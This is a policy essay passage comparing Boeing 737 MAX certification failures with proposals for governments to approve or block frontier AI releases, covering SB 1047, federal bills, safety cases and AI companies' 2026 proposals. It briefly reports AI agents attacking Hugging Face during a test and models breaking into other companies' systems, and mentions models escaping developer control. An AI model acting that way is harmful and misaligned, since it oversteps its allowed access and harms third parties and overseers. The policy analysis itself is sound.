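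Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", according to AirInsight, which quotes KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' report on the first crash. For less common flight conditions, Boeing used the stricter "hazardous" rating, but it multiplied the probability of an MCAS failure by the probability of being in those conditions, which it put at one in 1,000. A failure probability of one in 10,000 per hour would then meet the target of one in 10 million. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the guidance Boeing used for this calculation was meant for choosing test flights.

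The "major" rating also depended on how quickly pilots would react. Boeing assumed that they would notice the problem within one second and respond within another three. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would move the stabiliser just over one degree before the pilots corrected it. A full activation would take about nine seconds. Boeing took the pilots' reaction times from FAA guidance, but the reviewers found no studies to support them, and a NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer.

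Because of the lower rating, Boeing didn't test a full 2.5-degree movement in a simulator or examine repeated false activations, AirlineRatings reports. Boeing had reasoned that several activations would be no worse than one, because the crew would return the stabiliser to its proper position each time. It also didn't update its safety assessment of MCAS when it added the low-speed function, because it considered high speed the critical case. The assessment described a weaker version of MCAS than the one the FAA certified.

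### What the FAA knew

FAA staff involved in flight tests knew about the change, but certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training told the Transportation Department's Inspector General that they didn't (Courthouse News Service). AINonline's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) adds that Boeing hadn't submitted certification documents on the changes that made MCAS much more powerful.

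The documents the FAA did receive were of little help. Boeing had spread its description of MCAS across several of them, many adapted from those for the previous 737. The FAA received only a summary of the failure ratings, too late to influence the design, and the assumptions behind the ratings stayed in Boeing's internal papers. MCAS was also removed from the draft operating manual for crews, so the FAA's training specialists couldn't judge what pilots needed to learn.

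The FAA had planned to review MCAS itself, but late in the process it delegated the final approval to Boeing, according to Insurance Journal (2020). *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports that the agency relied on manufacturers to identify significant design changes, and that Boeing hadn't listed MCAS as one. Boeing's engineers didn't consider MCAS new, partly because a military tanker already had a version. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought Boeing should have presented it as new, because the MAX version worked quite differently.

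The rules for modified aircraft made the problem harder to see. The FAA certified the MAX as a new version of a 1967 design and reviewed mainly the parts Boeing had changed and the parts those changes affected. The angle-of-attack sensors had not changed, but a false reading could now move the stabiliser.

Until March 2017 the FAA could have refused the certificate, a power that European and American AI regulators lack. But it decided where to look partly from Boeing's own account of what was new and dangerous. If Boeing rated a function as less dangerous than it was, the specialists who could have corrected the rating might never review that function. The reviewers believed that FAA specialists who fully understood MCAS would probably have demanded an issue paper, and would then have discovered that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the control surface pilots use to raise the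 nose.

An AI regulator could make the same mistake if developers needed its approval only for models that had reached a threshold in their own frameworks. The hypothetical developer could then avoid needing approval by rewriting its biological threshold. To prevent this, the regulator would have to choose for itself which models to examine, or check the developer's reasons for placing a model below the threshold.

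### The crashes and the dispute over their cause

On 28 October 2018, a newly installed sensor on a Lion Air MAX in Indonesia gave false readings, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. An off-duty pilot travelling in the cockpit told the crew how to cut electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain didn't report that the crew had used the cut-out switches. The next day, MCAS activated more than 20 times while a different crew was flying the same aircraft, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

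The FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for this kind of stabiliser fault to the flight manual, but let the MAX keep flying. In an internal analysis that December, the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019, false readings set off MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later.

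The Indonesian investigators listed nine factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash (Molloy, *Lion Air Flight 610*, 2019). These included Boeing's design and its assumptions about pilots, but also failures outside the company. A Florida repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor, and nobody caught the fault after installation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) also mentions poor pilot training.

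Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS in their final report, published in December 2022, and attributed the false readings to an electrical fault. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that MCAS was to blame, but thought that something, probably a bird, had hit the sensor. It also complained that the investigators had paid too little attention to how the crew responded.

Investigators in Washington disagreed mainly about the FAA and Boeing. The Democratic majority on the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed Boeing's technical assumptions, its management's lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (quoted in the committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan" (Airline Weekly, *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination'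 of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*). Their leaders had earlier said that the FAA followed its process but that some assumptions behind its decisions needed re-examining.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, which wasn't an accident investigation, partly supports the Republicans. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules for modified designs, but that those rules didn't adequately cover how systems and crews interact. There is also good evidence of concealment, because Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had been deceptive about MCAS with the FAA group responsible for training requirements.

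Too few FAA engineers knew enough about MCAS to notice the danger, whether Boeing hid it or misjudged it. This left the FAA vulnerable to both concealment and a poor process, even though the first calls for penalties and the second for new rules.

### What Congress changed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It made several changes to how the FAA certifies airliners:

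- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, including how the system might fail.
- The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how people will behave.
- The FAA must approve the individual employees who act for it, and manufacturers may not interfere with their work.

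The disclosure duty deals most directly with what went wrong. It applies because of what a system does, regardless of the manufacturer's severity rating, so Boeing would have had to describe MCAS in full even if it still rated a false activation as only "major". Another part of the duty still depends on the manufacturer's judgment, because it covers failures that the manufacturer has concluded would be hazardous or catastrophic. The FAA has also revised its guidance, as the act required, so that manufacturers document failures and expected pilot response times more clearly.

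The act also barred the FAA from certifying airliners after December 2022 unless they had modern crew-alerting systems. Boeing hadn't finished certifying two more versions of the MAX by then, so Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing made other safety improvements to the whole MAX fleet.

The FAA had already become stricter when it reapproved the MAX in November 2020. It made the findings on Boeing's design changes itself and required the company to explain how those changes affected the whole aircraft, according to HSToday's account of a later Inspector General's review. But Senate Commerce Committee investigators concluded that Boeing still inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

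Reviews since then describe incomplete progress. In February 2021 the Inspector General wrote that "much work remains" on the FAA's certification guidance and processes (Gates). The later review found that the agency was still writing some of the lessons of the MAX into its procedures. In 2024 an expert panel created by the act reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit to protect the employees who act for the FAA, but that managers could still retaliate against them, for instance when setting their pay. These reviews mostly examine procedures and working conditions, so they give only indirect evidence of whether the FAA would now catch a wrongly rated function.

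### Delegation and the accident rate

The best argument for delegation is that flying became very safe while regulators relied on it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted in 2019 that the world averaged one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and that American airlines had lost one passenger in an accident in more than ten years. That American record ended in January 2025, when an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Most aviation authorities delegate some certification work. The review did not treat extensive delegation as unsafe in itself, provided the regulator stayed involved and supervised it properly.

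There are also practical reasons to delegate. Boeing's engineers know the aircraft better than anyone at the FAA, and the agency would have trouble hiring enough specialists to replace a unit of 1,500.

The safety record shows that flying can be safe under delegation, but not how much delegation contributes to that safety. Better engines, training, air traffic control and accident investigation also made flying safer. An average over millions of flights, most of them in older designs, can also hide a dangerous new design.

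The FAA can delegate some findings and check others itself. For example, it can let a manufacturer's employees confirm that the seats meet the fire rules, provided that its own engineers check the severity ratings before deciding which findings to delegate.

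## Proposals to let regulators approve or block developers' choices

American legislators and researchers have proposed letting officials keep an AI model off the market until they are satisfied with it, as the FAA can with airliners. In 2026 the AI companies made their own proposals. Some of these plans would let a government block a release, while others that sound equally strict would only let it examine the model.

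### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have made it illegal to release a sufficiently dangerous model and let California's Attorney General go to court to stop the release, but developers wouldn't have needed the state's permission beforehand. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. It would have barred developers from releasing such a model, or using it for much beyond training and evaluation, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

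Developers would still have written their own "safety and security protocol", the bill's name for a framework, but its protections would have had to be good enough to meet a duty of reasonable care. In judging this, a court could have considered the protocol's quality, whether the developer had followed it, and whether it was worse than those of developers with comparable models. SB 53, the law California passed a year later, kept the duty to follow the document but dropped the test of its quality.

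The state regulator proposed in SB 1047 had limited powers, and it shrank as the bill advanced. The March 2024 version provided for a state body to oversee development, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). By June this was a Frontier Model Division under a five-member Board of Frontier Models. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Division would have received every protocol and, within 10 business days, any change to one. It would also have reviewed developers' yearly certifications, accredited auditors, and advised the Attorney General on possible violations. It could not have rejected a protocol or stopped a release. From 2028, however, developers would have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before releasing a model, so a private auditor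 could have held up a release.

Amendments in August, many of them along lines suggested by Anthropic, abolished the Division (thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*). The final text replaced the certificate with a yearly audit. The Board grew to nine members, including experts in AI safety and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It would have approved changes to the compute thresholds, helped to set rules for auditors, and had a role in guidance on preventing critical harms. Developers would have had to consider that guidance but could have disregarded it.

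The main power belonged to the Attorney General, who could ask a court for an injunction against any violation of the act, even if nobody had yet been hurt. The Attorney General could seek a financial penalty only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a later violation, so a developer that had spent $1 billion on computing to train a model could owe up to $100 million for a first violation.

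The hypothetical developer that replaced its biological threshold for novices with one for experts would have gained little under SB 1047. The risk to the public is the same under both thresholds, and the Attorney General could have pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic both count help to novices. His main problem would have been timing, because the developer would have had 30 days to send him a changed protocol and 30 days after the release to send a statement of compliance, so he might have learned of the change and the launch only after both had happened. The statement would have had to assess the risk that following the protocol wouldn't be enough to prevent a critical harm, whereas SB 53 doesn't require companies to assess whether their protocols are adequate.

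SB 1047 failed after Newsom vetoed it (CalMatters, *SB 1047*, 2024). In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out models by cost and size, when a smaller specialised model might be just as dangerous. That is a fair criticism of the bill's coverage, but it doesn't justify letting developers release unreasonably dangerous models. New York's legislature passed a similar ban on releasing such models in 2025 but repealed it before it took effect.

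### From a federal licence to compulsory testing

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, published a one-page plan for federal licensing in September 2023. An independent oversight body would have licensed companies that built sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4. To hold a licence, a company would have needed programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing its data and reporting incidents. The body could also have audited applicants. Licensing bodies can normally refuse or revoke licences, so the plan would have given the government power to block developers. But the conditions concerned whether a company had the required programmes, and the plan didn't set a level of danger at which the body should refuse a licence.

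The plan remained an outline. Two years later the senators introduced a narrower bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). It would require anyone developing a system trained with more than 10^26 operations to join a Department of Energy testing programme and to hand over the system's code, training data and weights on request. A developer that didn't comply couldn't deploy the system, including by publishing its weights, and would owe at least $1 million for each day of violation.

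The bill sets no minimum test result for releasing a model. The department would run classified tests, give the developer a report on the risks, and recommend ways to contain them. A developer that had cooperated could release its model immediately afterward, even if the results were terrible. Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025) accurately describes the bill as creating a "mandatory federal review system", though developers would not need the department's approval to release a model.

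Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) agrees that the bill doesn't give the department regulatory oversight, but calls it a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would be certain to turn into active regulation. The bill's text gives some support to this prediction because it sets no deadline for the tests. Officials could claim that a developer hasn't finished participating until the testing is finished. A court might disagree, but a developer that launched before then would risk a large fine, because the daily fine has a minimum and no maximum.

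Hawley and Blumenthal seem to have intended the programme to prepare for licensing. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend permanent oversight to Congress, including certification and licensing requirements. It would also develop options up to "potential nationalization" if superintelligence seemed likely to arise. The department couldn't expand its own powers, since even a new definition of the systems covered would need a joint resolution of Congress. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced and had gone no further by June 2026.

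### Licences and safety cases in the research literature

Markus Anderljung and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, made the best-known academic case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that a government needs a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that officials can see what developers are doing, and a way to make developers comply. To ensure compliance, they considered giving a supervisory authority powers to enforce the standards and requiring companies to get a license before deploying a frontier model, and perhaps before developing one.

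Their order matters, because a licence is only as strict as the standard it enforces. If the standard requires a company to assess its risks and let outsiders examine the model, an official can refuse a company that skipped the assessment but has no clear ground for refusing one that assessed a grave risk and accepted it. The paper proposed initial standards that mostly covered such procedures, and left the acceptable level of risk for later. No government has adopted this kind of licence.

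Proposals for safety cases start with the outcome to avoid. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues suggested that a developer should first specify which outcomes would be unacceptable, then argue that its AI system is very unlikely to cause them in the setting where it will operate. They described four kinds of argument a developer can make: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls around it would prevent one, that it can be trusted not to cause one even though it could, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The last two are still largely theoretical.

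The hypothetical developer couldn't use the argument from inability, because its tests show that the model gives novices substantial help with known agents. It would have to argue from control, with evidence that its filters and monitoring withstand serious attempts to get around them. Ordinary safeguards probably wouldn't be enough. It wouldn't matter that the developer's framework no longer had a threshold for novices, because in a safety case the developer's thresholds are evidence that a reviewer can doubt.

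Clymer and colleagues also wanted reviewers to consider a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case. This addresses the complaint that people asked to show that a system is safe tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. Someone other than the developer would have to be paid to write the risk case.

A safety case gives a government the power to block a developer's choice only if the developer needs the government to accept the case. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Marie Buhl and colleagues discussed how developers could use safety cases for their own decisions and how regulators could require them. They acknowledged that the method was still immature for AI. A safety case is harder to write before training than before release, because the developer has to predict what the model will be able to do. One practical solution is to divide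 the training run into stages and require a new safety case before each stage, based on tests of the model so far.

### The companies' proposals of 2026

OpenAI came close to that idea in 2026 when it called for mandatory national rules and for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. The effect of such rules would depend on who must accept the safety case. If the developer's own board accepts it, officials can at most ask for a copy, whereas a regulator with that role could stop a model months before anyone could use it. In early December OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future" (Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*).

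Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies, with what his later outline called "employee-like access". Such an evaluator could find out within days that a developer had moved a threshold because of a launch date, while a regulator in Sacramento or Brussels might never learn of it. But the evaluator could only report the change. Senator Adam Schiff, writing the next day, called independent monitors one of the most promising suggestions and said the law should require them at every company (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). The White House's Super Intelligence Force has since given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. Based on what is public so far, those auditors couldn't stop a release either.

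Anthropic's first draft of a federal bill included a narrow way to stop a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could act, by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. It would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. The draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model and would override some state laws.

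In a case against the hypothetical developer, the department could present the tests showing that the model gives novices substantial help. The developer would answer that nobody knows of any novice who is planning an attack, so the risk isn't "near-term". A judge might well accept that, and the model would stay on sale until somebody identified such a novice.

In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June fits his point. The Commerce Department took the model offline with a letter, but under the draft it would apparently have needed a court order. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this change, but it also has a legitimate complaint about the process, since a judge would at least have required a reason.

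On 30 November Amodei published an outline that went considerably further. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), the outline would let the government block models that independent tests showed to be unsafe, and would set mandatory safety thresholds that a company must meet before advancing its models. Companies would also have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, and might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Amodei still opposed a general pause, which he called infeasible and undesirable. Some safety experts replied that his plan wouldn't stop the most dangerous advances.

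The company has written its own thresholds since 2023. It now wants a law that would set some mandatory thresholds and let officials block releases that the company itself would have approved. It has not yet published bill text for this proposal, so it is unclear whether the October draft's limits on the government would remain.

### Bills before Congress after the November elections

Members of Congress have proposed almost every combination of who could stop a model and when. The table covers the main federal proposals of 2026 that would create such a power.

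| Proposal | Who would decide | When | Could the government refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | The Commerce Secretary, using federal safety standards | Before internal use or release, and in emergencies | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department, relying on independent testers | Before release | Yes; a release needs approval |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | A new regulator in the Commerce Department, relying on independent testers | After an evaluation | Yes, but without binding safety standards |
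| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency (NSA) | Before release or a substantial modification | In effect, until the developer carries out its recommendations or the deadline passes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security | After an incident | It could order a slowdown or shutdown but wouldn't approve releases |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Before development and again before deployment | Yes, and always for superintelligence |
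| National AI Charter Act, a framework without bill text | Congress or a new authority, depending on the company's size | Every 10 years for the company; before release for high-risk systems | Yes |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the first three bills. It would place government evaluators inside the companies, while MONITOR and FRONTIER would leave the testing to independent organisations. It would also let CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, set limits on how fast a company's models may gain capabilities, and require a specified level of human oversight. None of the three would override stricter state laws. In September, by contrast, Senate negotiators were considering a draft that would have displaced state laws, and would also have created a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would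 let Washington block unsafe models*).

Most provisions of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after enactment, but the Secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately. If Congress passed the bill in mid-2027, developers could go on applying only their own thresholds until the end of 2028, unless officials declared an emergency.

The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by a Democrat and a Republican, would work faster. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the NSA would have 30 days to examine a model for serious cyber, chemical, biological and radiological threats, and could take another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model. If the agency recommended stronger safeguards for a model that helps novices, the developer would generally have to add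 them even if the model had not reached the threshold in the developer's own framework.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let regulators intervene much later. It would require developers to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026), and a company that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face made people want such a power, yet the department might have been unable to use it in that case. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, the attack, disclosed two days before the bill's introduction, began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI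 had not released.

The last two proposals in the table would change the industry far more than a review of thresholds requires. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence, temporarily halt some other advanced models, and set prison terms of up to 20 years for people who recklessly break the law (Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026)). Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework borrows from the supervision of national banks. An AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress itself to approve its charter, and couldn't own both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026)).

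Any bill not passed before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Lieu wants his passed by then. The others will probably need new versions in the next Congress, and could then face a veto from President Trump, who stated in his June executive order on testing models that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs to end debate, but overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. If every Democrat voted to override, they would still need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

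Some Republicans are interested. Celeste Maloy of Utah is one of the SAFE AI Act's three sponsors, and a new bipartisan House caucus on AI safety has more than two dozen members, according to Lau and colleagues. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies opportunities for bipartisan bills but calls their scope and timing uncertain. Congress seems more likely to pass a power to halt a model in an emergency than a requirement that regulators approve every release, because legislators can vote for the emergency power without deciding what level of risk is acceptable.

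### What officials know, and how quickly they can act

Opponents of approval power argue that a regulator will always know less about a model than its developer. This is true of most aspects of a model, and the European AI Office's small staff shows how hard the gap is to close. But approval power lets an official who doesn't understand why a model is safe withhold consent until the developer explains it.

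Governments also know some things that developers don't. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who sponsors the American AI Security Act, said outside testing organisations lack the security clearances to replace a government review. To judge whether a model's advice would really help someone build a weapon, an evaluator may need classified knowledge of how weapons programmes succeed and fail. This is a good reason to involve the state in biological and nuclear thresholds, but a much weaker one for thresholds on automated AI research, where nearly all the relevant knowledge is inside the companies.

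An ignorant regulator with approval power can still do damage, either by approving a dangerous model or by keeping a harmless one from people who would benefit. The objection therefore seems strongest as an argument about which decisions officials should make. They are better placed to judge whether a biological test was fair than to redesign a company's safeguards.

A more practical worry is that reviews would be too slow. Companies update their models every few months, and a regulator that took as long as nuclear regulators do would still be reviewing one model when its replacement was ready. The American AI Security Act deals with this by letting the developer go ahead if the government misses its deadline. This protects developers from delays, but it also means that an understaffed agency approves models by default, and that a developer can improve its chances by submitting several models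 at once. If a missed deadline meant refusal instead, a government could stop a model just by cutting the reviewers' budget.

A review of 30 to 60 days isn't long compared with the delays that developers now impose on themselves. Amodei said in November that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Officials could also start their review while a model was still in training. Dangers that arise before release are a harder timing problem. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a regulator whose consent is needed only for a release could not have blocked that test. The SAFE AI Act's tests before internal use would help address such dangers, though a model can also do harm while it is being tested.

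### Capture and protection for incumbents

A regulator that works closely with a few companies may begin to adopt their views, and rules that large companies help to write may keep smaller rivals out. Anderljung and colleagues warned of this even though they favoured regulation. Companies' enthusiasm for rules is some evidence for the concern. Anthropic has circulated its own bill, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic want industry-led standards in Europe.

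Most of the proposals exempt small companies. SB 1047 would have applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train, a figure that the state's regulator couldn't lower. The AI Kill Switch Act uses the same cost cutoff and adds a $500 million revenue test for systems offered to others. These bills wouldn't burden a start-up that builds an app on somebody else's model. A new company trying to compete at the frontier could be at a disadvantage, since it would have to pay for reviews before it had much income, while an existing developer would already have staff who knew the officials. A revenue test would exempt such a new company, but its first model could be as dangerous as an established developer's.

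An industry can capture any kind of overseer, including an auditor or a standards body. If developers alone set the thresholds, the industry already has the control that critics of capture fear. Legislators can reduce the danger of capture by funding the regulator from compulsory fees and requiring it to publish the reasons for its decisions. SB 1047's Board would have had seats for the AI industry and open-source developers alongside safety experts.

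Capture by politicians may be the more serious risk. If the White House had to approve every frontier release, it could favour friendly companies or punish critics, and justify either decision on national security grounds. Anthropic's experience in June shows how little explanation a company might get. The best protection is a written standard with a right of appeal to a court, and most of the bills would have to spell out both in detail.

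### Responsibility after approval

If the government approves a model that later helps someone kill people, the developer will say that it did what the government asked. Staff may also become less careful once a regulator has approved a model. This happened to some extent in aviation, where a certificate reassured people about a system few had examined.

Whether a regulator's approval would protect a developer from lawsuits depends on the statute. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that patients generally couldn't use state law to sue the maker of a medical device over its safety if the Food and Drug Administration had approved the device through its full review. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a patient sue over the warning on a drug that the same agency had approved. Congress had expressly displaced state requirements for devices but not for drugs.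 An AI bill could follow either example. SB 1047 expressly left duties under other laws in place, and the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable to third parties for unintended actions by their models, so neither bill makes the government's view a defense.

Responsibility is also already unclear, though the objection assumes otherwise. A developer that follows its own weak threshold can already tell a California court that it broke no rule. Approval would give the developer a better excuse, but the officials who approved the model would have to explain their decision publicly, which nobody in government has to do today.

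### Free speech

American companies have a constitutional argument against being told what to write. A California law required social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it forced companies to express views on controversial subjects. A developer could make the same argument against a rule requiring it to publish a biological threshold it thought exaggerated.

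The state would reply that a threshold is a fact about a product's safety, like a warning label, and that courts let governments require considerable factual disclosure. The state could avoid most of this argument by regulating what the developer does. For example, a rule could require certain safeguards for any model able to help novices make known agents. Such a rule wouldn't require the developer to say anything, and the developer could still criticize it in its framework.

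An order blocking a release could also face a free speech challenge, because a developer that planned to publish a model's weights would claim that they are speech. Courts are very suspicious of orders that stop speech before it happens. American courts have given computer code some protection while allowing the government to regulate what the code does, but they haven't settled how this applies to AI models. The government would have a decent chance of winning if it acted because a model could help someone make a pathogen, but a much worse chance if it objected to the model's opinions. A statute that limits officials to listed physical dangers would therefore be more likely to survive a challenge than one that lets them block anything "unsafe".

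### Conflicts of interest and people who never agreed to the risk

Representative Sara Jacobs made the simplest argument for approval when she presented the SAFE AI Act: "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception." She complained that companies write their own rules while their models break into other companies' systems (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). The people who set a threshold usually hold shares in the company, which earns more if the threshold is high. Even if they are honest, they may find reassuring evidence more convincing than evidence of danger.

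The economist Steven Shavell gave a more general reason in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He argued that the threat of lawsuits works well when companies understand their risks better than officials do, but badly when a company couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause.

In an example with invented numbers, delaying a model to add stronger safeguards would cost the developer $1 billion, and releasing it now would add a one-in-1,000 chance of an attack causing $2 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $2 billion, so society would benefit from the delay. But the developer can't lose more than it is worth. If it is worth $500 billion, its expected loss is $500 million, half the cost of the delay, so a purely profit-seeking company would release the model now even if it were certain to lose every lawsuit afterwards.

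The victims of such an attack wouldn't have agreed to the risk, and most might never have used the model, whereas a customer can choose another chatbot. Somebody has to decide on behalf of everyone else, and an elected government has a better claim to do that than a company's risk committee, even if the committee knows more. Officials should therefore have the final say on how much risk to other people is acceptable, though this doesn't necessarily mean that every model should need their approval.

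### Minimum thresholds compared with case-by-case approval

A government could have that final say without reviewing each release by setting minimum thresholds in a rule. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, recommends a similar approach in federal law. An agency would set standards through a formal process, drawing on the best practices in companies' own commitments, and require every developer to meet them. The agency would also have emergency powers.

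Suppose a rule bars developers from releasing a model that gives novices substantial help with known biological agents without certain safeguards. A developer could still delete its own threshold for novices, but the rule would still apply. Its lawyers would know this before the launch, and no official would have to notice the deletion. Under case-by-case approval, officials would probably reach the same result after a month or two of review, and developers with harmless models would have to wait too.

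The advantage is smaller if the developer only raises its threshold to the point where a model makes novices more likely than not to succeed. If the rule uses the phrase "substantial help" without a measure, the developer can claim that its new threshold is a reasonable reading. If the rule contains a figure, such as doubling novices' success rate in a standard laboratory test, the developer must ask the agency to change the figure and comply with the existing one in the meantime. This prevents the developer from reinterpreting the rule to suit itself, but it also holds back a developer whose new evidence is sound. An official deciding on one model could consider that evidence immediately.

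When a danger is one that nobody foresaw, requiring approval is clearly better than relying on rules. An official who must consent to a release can ask about anything the tests turned up, including an unexpected ability to disable power grids, which a rule about biological weapons wouldn't cover.

Neither fixed thresholds nor case-by-case approval works if the developer alone does the measuring. A company facing a fixed threshold has a strong incentive to find its model slightly below it, so a rule needs independent evaluators who can test the model with its refusals switched off. With such evaluators, the two approaches work fairly well together. A developer could release a model without consent if the evaluators confirmed that it was below every minimum threshold, and would need approval if it was above one or if the evaluators disagreed with the developer. Regulators would also have an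 emergency power to deal with unexpected problems. Officials could then spend their time on the few models where a decision is difficult. The SAFE AI Act has most of these parts, since it combines federal standards and government evaluators with the Secretary's power to block a release.

The agency would still have to choose the first minimum thresholds. It could start with those that several companies already share, as ARI's proposal suggests. An obvious candidate is the threshold for models that can help novices make known biological or chemical agents. But developers who expect their voluntary thresholds to become law have a reason to make the next ones vaguer or higher. The agency could reduce that incentive by taking its first minimums from frameworks that companies published before the bill was introduced.
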